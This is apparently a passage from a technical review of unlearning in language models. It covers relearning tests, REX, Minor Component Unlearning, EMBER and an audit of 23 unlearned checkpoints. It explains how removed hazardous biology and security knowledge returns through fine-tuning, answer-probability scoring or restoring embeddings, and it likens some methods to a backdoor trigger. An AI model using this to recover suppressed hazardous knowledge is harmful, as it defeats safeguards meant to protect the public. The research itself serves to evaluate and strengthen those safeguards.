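### When training is already over

Gradient routing, SGTM, GRAM and filtering all need labels before training starts, so the developer has to predict which subjects will cause trouble. A developer can realistically do this for virology, but can't foresee every person who might later ask a company to remove their details. Adding a subject afterwards means training again. UNDO can start from a finished model, but only a developer with a large budget could afford it.

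*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces REX, a method meant to create a removable part in mixture-of-experts models that have already finished pretraining. In each layer, REX copies the eight experts used most for hazardous text relative to general text, and weakens the originals. It then continues training, with hazardous text updating only the copies and general text updating only the original experts. A penalty on the router steers each kind of text to the experts it updates. Finally, REX deletes the copies and applies a light round of RMU to the remaining model.

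That last step does much of the work. In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, deleting the copies lowered accuracy on hazardous biology questions only from 83.2% to 62.9%, and RMU brought it down to 32.4%. Jin and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 250 million tokens of general instructions, leaving out the life sciences:

| Method | Hazardous biology before fine-tuning | Hazardous biology after | General knowledge (MMLU) after |
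|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 84.0% | 82.2% |
| RMU | 44.1% | 78.3% | 82.0% |
| REX, copies deleted after fine-tuning | 32.4% | 42.8% | 78.7% |
| REX, copies deleted before fine-tuning | 32.4% | 63.0% | 79.4% |

The paper's headline result of 42.8% applies when the developer fine-tunes the model with the copied experts still attached and deletes them just before release. The last row covers the case where someone downloads the released model and fine-tunes it. Accuracy there rose by about 30 points without any training text from the life sciences, so much of the knowledge must still have been in the weights that REX kept.

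## Testing whether removed knowledge comes back

A relearning test has to show whether an edited model still held the knowledge or learned it again from the further training. Lee, Kim and Jo's test needed a model that had never had the knowledge, and someone editing a model rarely has one when the facts come from pretraining.

### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found a way to do without one. They begin with a definition of removal. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let $Y$ be the answer, treated as random, and let $\theta$ be the weights that training produces when that answer is the true one. An unlearning procedure $U$ removes the fact if

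$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information. In other words, nobody who examined the edited weights could do better than a coin toss at guessing the year. We can't calculate this for a real model, but we can show that a procedure fails. If someone recovers the answer without being told it, the weights must have contained it.

The test has three steps:

1. The tester collects facts that nobody could infer from one another. Knowing that Juan Carlos I became king of Spain in 1975 doesn't help anyone date the release of *Pac-Man*.
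2. The tester splits the facts at random into two sets, $T$ and $V$, and unlearns both.
3. The tester fine-tunes the edited model on $T$ and measures its accuracy on $V$.

Training on $T$ can't teach the model the facts in $V$. But if unlearning gave the model a general tendency to fail on questions of this kind, training on $T$ can undo that tendency and bring back the answers in $V$.

Deeb and Roger applied this to Llama 3 8B, with 628 questions in $T$ and 157 in $V$. They used three sets of facts from pretraining: the dates of 20th-century events, questions from MMLU, and hazardous questions from WMDP. Many WMDP questions tested the same fact or skill, so filtering left only 785 of 3,260. Unlearning used plain statements, while retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions, so a method couldn't pass by suppressing one format.

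They tested RMU, gradient difference and training on wrong answers, each at a strength that lowered accuracy on other questions by no more than 5%. Their measure was

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after retraining}}$$

For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was above 88% with every method. This slightly overstates how much knowledge came back, because a model that guesses among four options scores about 25%. If the original model scored 60%, guessing alone would give a recovery rate of 42%. A rate of 88% would then mean an accuracy of about 53%, which is still roughly four-fifths of the way from guessing to the original score.

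Stronger unlearning didn't help much. Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on unrelated questions fell to 25%, and retraining still brought back most of the dates. Damage to the rest of the model therefore doesn't show that the target knowledge is gone.

A low recovery rate is harder to interpret than a high one. Deeb and Roger point out that a method might hide each fact in a separate part of the model, in which case retraining on $T$ might not recover $V$. The test also doesn't suit skills such as programming, because training on one part of a skill improves the rest. Rewording the questions is a check that takes less compute, but it can only reveal knowledge that some prompt can reach. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes models that seem to have forgotten less when the questions are reworded.

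### Why facts from pretraining are the fairer test

Invented facts seem ideal for this test because the tester can make them independent of one another. Deeb and Roger generated random names and birth years, fine-tuned the model on them, and then applied unlearning to remove them. A model that had never learned the birth years reached at most 31.2% accuracy on $V$ after training on $T$, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so learning some of the birth years helped little in predicting the others.

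The results differed sharply from those for pretraining facts. RMU still had a high recovery rate, but the rates for gradient difference and training on wrong answers were below 35%. Someone who tested only on birthdays would have concluded that these two methods remove most of what they target. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes, which later training can easily reverse. Pretraining facts, which are the kind editors usually want to remove, may have appeared in many documents over a long period of training.

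This comparison relies on one set of invented facts, and its result was sensitive to small flaws in them. In an earlier version, a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and retraining recovered the information after unlearning. After Deeb and Roger replaced the duplicates, retraining mostly failed to recover it.

The finding still matters because much of the evidence on where to edit comes from facts that researchers added to a model themselves, such as those about the fictitious authors in TOFU and the invented people that Boglioni and colleagues used. Researchers can compare the edited model with one that never learned these facts, or record exactly which weights hold them. But an edit that permanently removes an added fact may not permanently remove one learned in pretraining.

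### Recovery without any forgotten examples

Knowledge can return even when the new training contains nothing from the forget set. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, studied image classifiers that had to unlearn particular training images. Accuracy on those images was around 50% after unlearning, but fine-tuning on the retained images alone raised it to nearly 100% across a wide variety of unlearning methods.

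They also retrained a model from scratch without the forgotten images. It scored 50% on them, presumably because half of them resembled other images enough for it to recognise, and it stayed at 50% after the same fine-tuning. So the unlearned models matched the retrained model's score before fine-tuning but were very different from it internally.

The distance between the original and the unlearned weights, $\lVert \theta_u - \theta_o \rVert_2$, predicted how well a model would resist relearning. So did linear mode connectivity, which means that the loss stays low for every weighted average of the two sets of weights. When the loss stays low in this way, further training can probably move the unlearned model back towards the original without first making it worse. Siddiqui and colleagues used these two properties to design unlearning methods that resist relearning better than earlier ones.

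Language models don't always behave this way. Tian and Zhou briefly fine-tuned on Wikipedia text and didn't recover the knowledge RMU had hidden, but Jin and colleagues trained for much longer on general instructions and recovered most of it. The models and training data also differed, so the amount of text may not fully explain the difference, but a short test on unrelated text is clearly not enough to show that hidden knowledge won't come back.

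Accuracy alone also can't show which kind of forgetting has occurred. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) therefore compares a model's activations before unlearning, after unlearning and after relearning. Its main measure, the mean PCA distance, tracks how far the activations have drifted. The paper combines this with other diagnostics to distinguish four kinds of forgetting, based on whether the forgetting is reversible and whether it is catastrophic, meaning that it also ruins the model's other abilities.

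Whether removed knowledge comes back depends on where the weights change and how widely. A small change near the output can reorder the final word scores while leaving the features in earlier layers intact. If "basketball" leads "golf" by 2 points, lowering its score by 3 changes the answer, and a little training can raise it again. Widespread changes across many layers are harder to reverse, but they are also more likely to be catastrophic. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* found one case of forgetting that was "seemingly" irreversible without being catastrophic, though longer or different training might have reversed it too.

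### Which directions come back

In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the directions in which activations move during unlearning and move back during relearning. They collected MLP activations from Llama-3.1-8B on forget-set text and applied principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions and sorts them by how much the activations vary along each. A few dominant components accounted for most of the variance, and the remaining minor components formed a long tail.

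Unlearning mostly changed the dominant components. For each component $v_k$, they measured how much of that change a relearning test reversed:

$$\text{recovery ratio}_k = \frac{\langle h_u - h_r,\, v_k\rangle}{\langle h_u - h_o,\, v_k\rangle}$$

where $h_o$, $h_u$ and $h_r$ are the activations before unlearning, after unlearning and after relearning. A ratio of 1 means that the activation has moved all the way back. It was often above 0.9 for dominant components and much lower for minor ones.

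A simplified, linear model of training suggests why. If $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along component $k$, then after $n$ steps of relearning

$$\text{recovery ratio}_k \approx 1 - \exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\, n)$$

for some constant $c$. Suppose the exponent for a dominant component has reached −3, so that 95% of the change has been reversed. A component with a hundredth of the variance has an exponent of −0.03, and only 3% of its change has been reversed. Dominant components are shared by almost all the forget-set text, so every relearning example pushes them in the same direction. Different examples push minor components in different directions, and these pushes largely cancel.

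The remedy, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), hides the dominant components from the unlearning loss. Before computing the loss, it removes the mean activation and the top $K$ components:

$$\mathcal{P}_\perp(h) = h - \sum_{k=1}^{K} \langle h, v_k\rangle\, v_k$$

Xiao and colleagues added this step to RMU and to MLP Breaking, a method that penalises an MLP layer while its new output points partly in the same direction as its original output. Suppose a layer's original output is $(10, 1)$. The first number is a dominant component, and the second is a minor component specific to the fact. Changing the output to $(-0.1, 1)$ makes it perpendicular to the original, which ends the MLP Breaking penalty but leaves the second number unchanged. MCU excludes the first number from the loss, so training has to change the second.

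They tested the edited models with Deeb and Roger's protocol. Most of the strongest models also used CIR, a method by two of MUDMAN's authors that removes dominant directions from the gradients instead of the loss. These are the accuracies on questions about hazardous computer security and biology, where guessing would give 25%:

| Method | Security: after unlearning | Security: after retraining | Biology: after unlearning | Biology: after retraining |
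|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 23.9% | 57.1% | 25.9% | 66.7% |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 26.7% | 49.8% |
| RMU with CIR | 28.0% | 50.5% | 27.9% | 47.6% |
| RMU with CIR and MCU | 31.7% | 43.3% | 32.2% | 39.5% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 29.9% | 58.8% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 22.1% | 29.7% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 22.8% | 26.4% |

The original model scored 57.6% on security and 64.0% on biology, so NPO's effect disappeared completely. The last row shows the best relearning result on both subjects, with almost no loss of general knowledge. Its MMLU scores were 64.7% and 64.5%, compared with 65.1% originally.

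The paper's main measure overstates MCU's own contribution. Xiao and colleagues emphasise how much accuracy rises during retraining, and MCU cut that rise from 17.0 to 5.7 points on security. But half of that improvement comes from a higher starting point, since the model without MCU began below chance at 20.2%. MCU lowered accuracy after retraining by 5.6 points on security and 3.3 on biology. Deeb and Roger put the uncertainty in their own scores at up to 5.5 points, so the biology result could be noise. CIR lowered MLP Breaking's accuracy after retraining by much more, 18.6 points on security and 29.1 on biology.

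MCU is also sensitive to leaving out the step that removes the mean. Without it, accuracy on biology after retraining was 35.4%, which is worse than not using MCU at all. In a tougher test, Xiao and colleagues trained the edited models to reproduce the original model's activations on $T$, and the model with MCU reached only 28.7% on security and 28.0% on biology. Nobody who had the original model would need to attack the edited one, but the test shows that the resistance isn't limited to ordinary fine-tuning.

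The idea that facts depend on minor components fits Merullo and colleagues' finding that dropping low-curvature directions from the weights hurt rare facts most. It may also be a problem for edits based on dictionary features, because SAE training favours common, high-energy patterns. The features an editor finds may therefore lie mostly along dominant components, where changes are easiest to reverse. The MCU experiments didn't include such edits.

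### An audit of 23 unlearned models

Shone and Dunlap's work on neurons at Anthropic led to the broadest check so far of unlearned models made by other people. They compared each neuron in public models that had unlearned hazardous computer security knowledge with the same neuron in the original model, to see how each unlearning method lowered accuracy. 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the work, gives the main counts.

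The audit tested 23 checkpoints, or saved versions of models, on the 1,987 questions in WMDP-Cyber and scored each question in two ways. The usual way is to show the model four options and see which letter it picks. Some checkpoints scored close to 25% on this, the score expected from random guessing. The other way leaves out the letters and compares the probabilities the model gives to the text of each answer.

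On the second measure, 14 of the 23 checkpoints still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning. Changing the scoring was enough to show this, without any retraining.

Ranking the right answer above three wrong ones is easier than producing it without a list of options, so the result doesn't show that these 14 models would give useful answers to someone who asked. It also doesn't show that the other nine have lost the knowledge. Shone and Dunlap describe two ways the methods appear to hide knowledge.

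One way of hiding knowledge works like a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes how a model behaves. Here, text about computer security triggers a disruption in the model's calculations. According to 凤凰网, the methods that look most successful on the usual test hide knowledge this way. The earlier forum post *unlearning via rmu is mostly shallow* likewise found that RMU mostly works by flooding the residual stream with junk when the model processes hazardous text.

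The other kind of method, which includes gradient ascent, NPO and TAR, acts near the output. The model seems to work out the answer in its middle layers, and changes in the later layers then suppress it. These methods update weights throughout the model or across many layers, so allowing training to change the weights that hold a fact doesn't mean that it will.

### What survives when an editor misses a carrier

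凤凰网 reports that for 15 of the 18 facts in the Anthropic study, researchers had to remove 44 to 273 neurons before the model got the fact wrong. After they disrupted the neurons involved in recalling who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Borges instead of García Márquez. This error is consistent with the model losing one fact but retaining others about Latin American literature.

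An edit can fail to last because it misses some of the parts that carry a fact, or because it adds a block and removes nothing. An invented example shows how these differ. Suppose two parts of a model recall an athlete's sport, and they add 4 and 2 to the right answer's lead over its nearest rival. Retraining on other athletes then halves any block that the edit added:

| Edit | Lead from the remaining carriers | Block | Lead after the edit | Lead after retraining |
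|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block only | 6 | −7 | −1 | 2.5 |
| Delete the larger carrier and add a block | 2 | −3 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Delete both carriers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With either of the first two edits, the model gives the same wrong answer until retraining brings back the right one. Only the third edit leaves no knowledge of the right answer in the model for retraining to recover.

Deeb and Roger built a model in which they knew an edit had missed the layers that carried the knowledge. They taught it random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it reached 98% accuracy. They then used gradient difference to unlearn some of the birthdays, training only the second half. Accuracy fell to 35% on those birthdays and was 82% on the ones meant to be kept. Retraining on $T$ quickly brought accuracy on the forgotten birthdays back to 83%.

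In the ordinary birthday experiment, where unlearning wasn't confined to the later layers, the same method had a recovery rate below 35%. This suggests that reaching the layers that hold a fact matters a great deal. But the layers may not explain the whole difference, because the second experiment also used different retain data and trained only on the tokens for the years.

### Should a finer unit last longer?

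Editing a smaller unit does less damage each time, so an editor can remove more of the parts that carry a fact. But the editor has to find them all, and a search could easily miss some when one fact involves as many as 273 neurons. A whole layer includes every part within it that carries the fact, but training a layer tends to find the easiest way to lower the loss, which is often a single block that covers the entire forget set.

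Deeb and Roger's protocol may also favour finer edits. Retraining on $T$ brings back hidden facts in $V$ by undoing a change that hides both sets, such as a block in one layer. If an editor instead hid each fact by changing a few neurons specific to it, retraining on $T$ might not undo the changes for $V$, and the edit would pass without having removed anything. A good relearning score for edits to neurons or single weights therefore needs support from other tests, such as probes or answer probabilities.

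The size of an edit also matters, since Siddiqui and colleagues found that models whose weights had moved further resisted relearning better. Suppose one edit changes 100 output vectors and another changes 10,000, moving each vector by 0.1. The total distances are $0.1 \times \sqrt{100} = 1$ and $0.1 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 10$. If the second edit lasts longer, the reason could be the choice of unit, the greater distance or the larger number of carriers it reached. For the first edit to match the second's total distance, it would have to move each of its 100 vectors by 1, which might cause damage that looks like forgetting.

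A fair comparison would use the same facts and loss for both units, match the total change in the weights, and edit the same layers and the same share of the parts that carry the fact. It would also include random edits of each size and compare only models that had kept similar accuracy on other questions. The relearning scores for PISCES don't come from such a comparison, because PISCES and the alternatives differ in size and method as well as unit. Guo and colleagues came closer with their lookup layers by fixing the number of trainable weights, though not how far those weights moved. Random components of the same size did nearly as well. On present evidence, the number of fact-carrying parts an edit reaches looks more important than how small the edited units are.

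## Comparing units on the same concepts

Studies of different units seldom use the same concepts and questions, so their scores can't be ranked against one another. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, by Suslik, Shafran and Geva, comes closest to a shared test. It compares edits to layers, dictionary features, groups of neurons and token embeddings. The method that looks best before relearning does badly after it, partly because it doesn't edit the embeddings.

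### One protocol for every method

Suslik and colleagues removed 18 concepts from Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Eleven came from Gur-Arieh and colleagues' tests of PISCES, and the seven new ones included COVID-19, heroin and Valentine's Day. The forget set for each concept was 300 sentences from Wikipedia pages about it, and another 300 Wikipedia sentences served as neutral text.

There were 100 questions about each concept and 100 about similar subjects, each in open and multiple-choice versions. Half the questions were for choosing settings and the other half for the final scores. Without that split, the best score among 144 settings would partly reflect luck.

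Each layer or feature method did get 144 settings per concept and model. To choose among them, Suslik and colleagues first rescaled multiple-choice accuracy $A$ so that guessing scores 0 and the unedited model scores 1:

$$\tilde{A} = \frac{A_{\text{edited}} - 0.25}{A_{\text{original}} - 0.25}$$

They then took the harmonic mean of forgetting ($1 - \tilde{A}$ on the concept), specificity $S$ and coherence $C$:

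$$H = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{1-\tilde{A}} + \dfrac{1}{S} + \dfrac{1}{C}}$$

$S$ combines accuracy on similar subjects with MMLU, and $C$ combines fluency with how well the model follows instructions. An edit that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 has an ordinary average of 0.63 but a harmonic mean of 0.25, so a method can't score well overall if it does badly on one of the three. Relearning did not affect which setting was chosen. Only the chosen setting was tested for relearning, with two passes of training on the kind of text used in the PISCES tests.

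### Editing the embeddings of a few words

Most erasure methods change the layers and leave the embedding matrix unchanged. But the vector for "Hogwarts" can carry information about Harry Potter before the first layer runs, and EMBER (embedding erasure) is meant to remove that information.

EMBER collects the tokens that occur in the 600 sentences and stacks their embeddings as the columns of a matrix $E$, which it approximates as

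$$E \approx ZY$$

The columns of $Z$ are shared directions, 100 for Gemma and 200 for Llama, and $Y$ gives how much of each direction each token contains. The method, sparse matrix factorisation, solves for $Z$ with $Y$ fixed, then for $Y$ with $Z$ fixed, and repeats, while keeping only the largest 1% of the coefficients for each direction, so that each direction appears in only a small set of tokens.

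EMBER shortlists directions that are at least twice as strong, on average, in tokens found only in the concept's sentences as in tokens found only in neutral sentences. It then prompts a language model to describe what the tokens in each direction have in common, without telling it the target concept, and uses a second prompt to check whether the description fits that concept. Separating these steps makes the model less likely to label a list of words about magic as Harry Potter just because that is the target.

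The last step subtracts the chosen directions from each affected token's embedding:

$$e_t \leftarrow e_t - \delta \sum_{i \in \text{chosen}} Y_{it}\, z_i$$

Suppose the embedding of "Hogwarts" is $0.9p + 0.3s$, where $p$ stands for Harry Potter and $s$ for schools. With $\delta = 1$, the edit removes $p$ exactly and leaves $0.3s$. With $\delta = 50$, it leaves $-44.1p + 0.3s$. Suslik and colleagues tried values of $\delta$ up to 200 and found that forgetting improved quickly as $\delta$ rose to about 50. At that strength, EMBER is more like clamping a dictionary feature to a negative value than deleting the concept.

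They also tried sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the same embeddings. An SAE usually learns from many varied activations, but an embedding matrix has only one vector per token. On Gemma, SAEs trained on the embedding matrix had a combined score of 0.41, against 0.72 for EMBER. On Llama, the scores were 0.25 and 0.79. For Harry Potter, an existing SAE found themes such as magic and witchcraft, whereas EMBER found a cluster of names that included Hogwarts and Voldemort. This comparison of two kinds of feature is fairly clean because both edits change the same matrix, although the rules for selecting features had to differ.

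### Directions from neurons that fire together

For the MLP layers, Suslik and colleagues used semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation (SNMF), following *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025). SNMF factorises a layer's neuron activations instead of embeddings. The coefficients in $Y$ can't be negative, so features can only add to one another. Each column of $Z$ is a group of neurons that tend to be active together. They limited each group to 1% of the layer's neurons. Barez and colleagues report that such features rival those of SAEs in small tests, but large comparisons are scarce.

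Multiplying a group by the layer's weights gives the direction it reads from in the residual stream and the direction it writes to. The SNMF edit applies directional ablation to both, but only in the neurons that carry the feature. A further filter drops neurons that contribute little, which leaves under 5% of Llama's MLP neurons to edit.

The direction contains everything the group writes, which may be more than the concept. In the invented two-neuron example, a group that matches LeBron James's activations writes $2.1b + 1.2c + 0.9d$, a mixture of basketball, Ohio and jazz. Ablating that direction from both output vectors removes everything the layer adds for LeBron, including Ohio and jazz. In a real group of about a hundred neurons, unrelated parts may largely cancel. But on Llama, SNMF by itself had the lowest scores of any method in the main comparison on both MMLU and multiple-choice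 questions about similar subjects, so perhaps the unrelated parts don't cancel enough.

### The ranking before and after relearning

Llama answered 84.4% of the multiple-choice questions about the concepts correctly before any edit. RMU, which fine-tunes a few layers, and CRISP, which Ashuach and colleagues designed to train dictionary features to stay quiet, both did better than SNMF at first:

| Method | After the edit | After the edit, with EMBER | After relearning | After relearning, with EMBER |
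|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 22.8% | 22.2% | 70% | 47% |
| CRISP | 36.9% | 26.9% | 76% | 52% |
| SNMF | 43.8% | 29.1% | 54% (five concepts only) | 35% |

RMU has the best result in the first column, before relearning, but relearning then restored about three-quarters of the original model's accuracy above guessing. Adding EMBER to RMU made almost no difference before relearning but lowered accuracy by 23 points afterwards, so a test without relearning would not have shown the benefit.

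The five-concept figures, averaged over five random seeds, help separate the effect of the unit from the effect of its coverage. After relearning, SNMF rose from 45.0% to 54.2%, EMBER alone from 40.8% to 52.6%, and the two together from 31.9% to 40.8%. Editing neuron features and editing embedding features therefore each remove something the other leaves. RMU rose from 23.0% to 67.9% on the same concepts. Suslik and colleagues conclude that methods which locate knowledge and then edit it resist relearning better than fine-tuning does. The Llama results fit this conclusion well, but on Gemma, CRISP with EMBER ended at 42% and SNMF with EMBER at about 44%, so the advantage isn't general.

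The questions usually contain the edited words, so EMBER may succeed partly because the model can't read the question, even though it still knows the answer. When asked who the main character in *Harry Potter* is, one edited Gemma model replied, "Please provide me with the context!" Describing the books without their usual names, or asking in another language, would help test this. Suslik and colleagues acknowledge that editing English tokens wouldn't suppress the concept in other languages. The edits may also be so large that two passes of training can't move the embeddings back. Gemma normally uses one matrix for both input embeddings and output scores, but EMBER changes only the input copy, so an attacker could restore it from the output copy.

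Rankings can also depend on the kind of further training. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 methods on hazardous biology. NPO and gradient difference generally withstood training on the forget set better than RMU did, but after training on unrelated tasks, RMU held up better than NPO on multiple-choice questions.

### Open questions and multiple choice

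PISCES looks like one of the best methods or the worst, depending on the question format. Suslik and colleagues compared it with the others on eight concepts, choosing settings first by multiple-choice results and then by open answers. These are Llama's accuracies on the removed concepts:

| Method | Chosen on multiple choice: open questions | Chosen on multiple choice: multiple choice | Chosen on open questions: open questions | Chosen on open questions: multiple choice |
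|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 74.5% | 86.2% | 74.5% | 86.2% |
| RMU | 4.8% | 25.2% | 3.5% | 24.2% |
| CRISP | 5.5% | 38.3% | 13.8% | 61.0% |
| SNMF | 10.0% | 38.2% | 10.0% | 65.3% |
| PISCES | 5.3% | 51.5% | 11.0% | 76.0% |

PISCES matches RMU on open questions in the first column, but it answers twice as many multiple-choice questions correctly as RMU does. For every method except RMU, settings chosen on open questions also transfer badly to multiple choice. The original tests of PISCES used only open questions, so they couldn't have revealed this weakness.

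*LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (Ye, Zhang and Wu, 2025) suggests a reason. Training a model not to write "1947" as Stephen King's year of birth lowers the probability of that token, but doesn't change the probability of the letter "A" when "A" is the label for 1947. In tests on Llama 3 8B, gradient ascent lowered the probability of the right answer by 42% on plain questions, 49% on fill-in-the-blank questions and 20% on multiple choice. When the model had to spell the answer one character at a time, which uses different tokens, the probability fell by only 15%.

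Guessing limits how far the multiple-choice score can be expected to fall. The model started at 71.5%, so even a fall to chance would have been a cut of 65%. Spelling has no such limit, and it gave the weakest result. Ye and colleagues also tried a rank-one edit that makes the model treat one person as another, such as Stephen King as Donald Trump. It beat gradient ascent in every format on Llama, but the cut was 71% on plain questions and only 25% on multiple choice. PISCES chooses features by the words they promote, so it may be failing for the same reason.

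No question format is always the hardest test of forgetting. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) found more forgetting on true-or-false questions than on multiple-choice or fill-in-the-blank ones. Open questions can mislead because a broken model also fails to state the fact, so it appears to have forgotten it. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, multiple-choice accuracy was 28% after NPO and 27% after RMU. On open questions, NPO appeared to remove much more, with the right fact in 2% of answers compared with 16% for RMU, but one of the NPO replies was just "@nate" repeated over and over.

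Even within multiple choice, results depend on how answers are scored. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) reports that fine-tuning restored accuracy when the model's choice was taken to be the most probable letter, but restored it less when the choice was taken to be the most probable answer text. Some of the accuracy regained in a relearning test may therefore come from a restored ability to pick letters.

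### What MMLU misses

RMU lowered Llama's MMLU score only slightly, from 65.0% to 62.2%, but it lowered accuracy much more on subjects similar to the target. Accuracy on those subjects fell from 92.4% to 78.0% on multiple-choice questions and from 79.3% to 44.9% on open questions. Similarly, CRISP lowered Gemma's MMLU score by 1.6 points but halved its accuracy on open questions about similar subjects, a drop of 40 points.

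Averaging is part of the reason, and it also hid much of CUT's damage to virology. The damage also tends to be close to the target. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) measured how close retained examples were to the forget set in the model's activations and found that the closest ones were damaged most. *PreUnlearn* (2026) accordingly reports losses separately for the forget set, nearby knowledge and distant knowledge. MMLU mostly measures the loss on distant knowledge. It is also entirely multiple choice, so it misses damage that appears only when the model has to produce an answer.

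Adding EMBER to RMU raised Llama's open accuracy on similar subjects from 44.9% to 56.4%, possibly because a gentler edit to the layers was then enough. It also made the removal less effective, as open accuracy on the removed concepts rose from 4.2% to 8.1%. Fluency scores differed little between methods. In the main comparison on Llama, every edited model had a combined score for fluency and following instructions between 1.90 and 1.95, compared with 1.96 for the original.

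### Prince Harry and Harry Potter

EMBER edits between 22 and 174 tokens per concept in Llama, at most 0.14% of the vocabulary, but a token such as "Harry" has other uses. To check whether the edits damaged those other uses, Suslik and colleagues had a language model write a prompt for each edited token that used it in an unrelated context, then compared the answers before and after the edit.

After SNMF and EMBER had removed Harry Potter from Gemma, the model still correctly identified Prince Harry as the Duke of Sussex. After Valentine's Day was removed from Llama, the model described the scent of a rose normally, but it defined "romance" as a musical style and got stuck in a loop when asked for a romantic film. After CRISP and EMBER had removed Halloween from Gemma, the model responded to a request to explain the concept of a ghost by explaining the letter "a".

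Incoherent answers were more common for words closely tied to the concept, as one would hope. The same pattern appeared with methods that don't edit embeddings, so EMBER isn't the only cause. Token selection is also rather crude. "Pol" was among the tokens edited to remove knowledge of ancient Rome, and it appeared in a prompt about Pol Pot, though the model answered that prompt correctly.

### What else differs between the methods

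It would be a mistake to read these results as a ranking of units, because the methods differ in several other ways.

The methods differ most obviously in edit size. SNMF changes few neurons but can subtract up to ten times the component it finds, and EMBER can subtract 200 times. RMU and CRISP learn their edits through training, so the size is whatever lowers their losses. As a control, Suslik and colleagues added random noise, scaled to EMBER's edits, to the same embeddings. The noise left Llama at 76.9% on the removed concepts, compared with 45.8% for EMBER, so the direction of the edit matters. But they tuned the strength of the noise separately, so the final edits may not have been the same size.

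**Tuning** is hard to equalise across methods. Each method had 144 settings, but combinations with EMBER had eight more for the embedding edit, and some of SNMF's fixed settings came from earlier experiments on 11 of the 18 concepts. Giving every method identical settings would be worse, because *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) found that many shared configurations made multimodal models forget indiscriminately. It recommends a separate search for each method.

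Which method ranks first can also depend on how the methods are scored. In *OpenUnlearning* (2025), gradient difference came first when the score counted only memorisation and general usefulness, because that score did not penalise excessive unlearning. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) reports the best trade-offs across all settings instead of choosing one. RMU's 70% after relearning may not be the best it can do, because a search that rewarded resistance to relearning might have picked a different setting.

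**The loss** also differs between RMU and CRISP, and SNMF has no training loss. This matters because the loss can affect which vectors are selected for editing. In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) held the optimiser, training batches and number of editable weights fixed, and chose MLP output vectors to suit each of two losses, NPO and a simplified version of it. The overlap between the two selections, measured as shared vectors divided by all vectors in either selection, was 0.143. With 100 vectors in each selection, that is 25 in common.

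In a separate experiment with 36 invented facts, Qian and colleagues knew which part of the model stored each fact. Unlearning through LoRA worked better for 35 of them, but the part that stored the fact was the better one to edit in only 17 cases. Comparing units with the same loss may therefore be unfair, because that loss may suit some units better than others.

The last concern is model size. The Gemma model here has 2 billion parameters and the Llama model has 8 billion. Sparsity measurements on open models make it likely that facts involve more neurons in larger models. If so, it will be harder to reach all the places that hold a concept.

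### The comparison nobody has run

No study has yet compared single neurons, attention heads, dictionary features, low-rank directions, single weights and whole layers using the same tests and concepts. Suslik and colleagues didn't edit attention heads, and Qian and colleagues' main tests compare different MLP output vectors with each other. A full comparison would need to match the size of the edits, try several losses for each unit, and run every edit with and without a change to the embeddings. Otherwise a unit could score worse only because editing it doesn't change one of the places where the model stores the concept.

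The models that Boglioni and colleagues built are a possible starting point, since the weights that store each invented person's details are known. However, they would favour edits to single weights, because each group of people is stored in its own random 5% of the eligible weights, which are scattered across the model and exclude the input embeddings. A version that stored some facts in whole neurons, some in heads and some in embeddings would allow each kind of edit to be tested on facts stored in the unit it changes.
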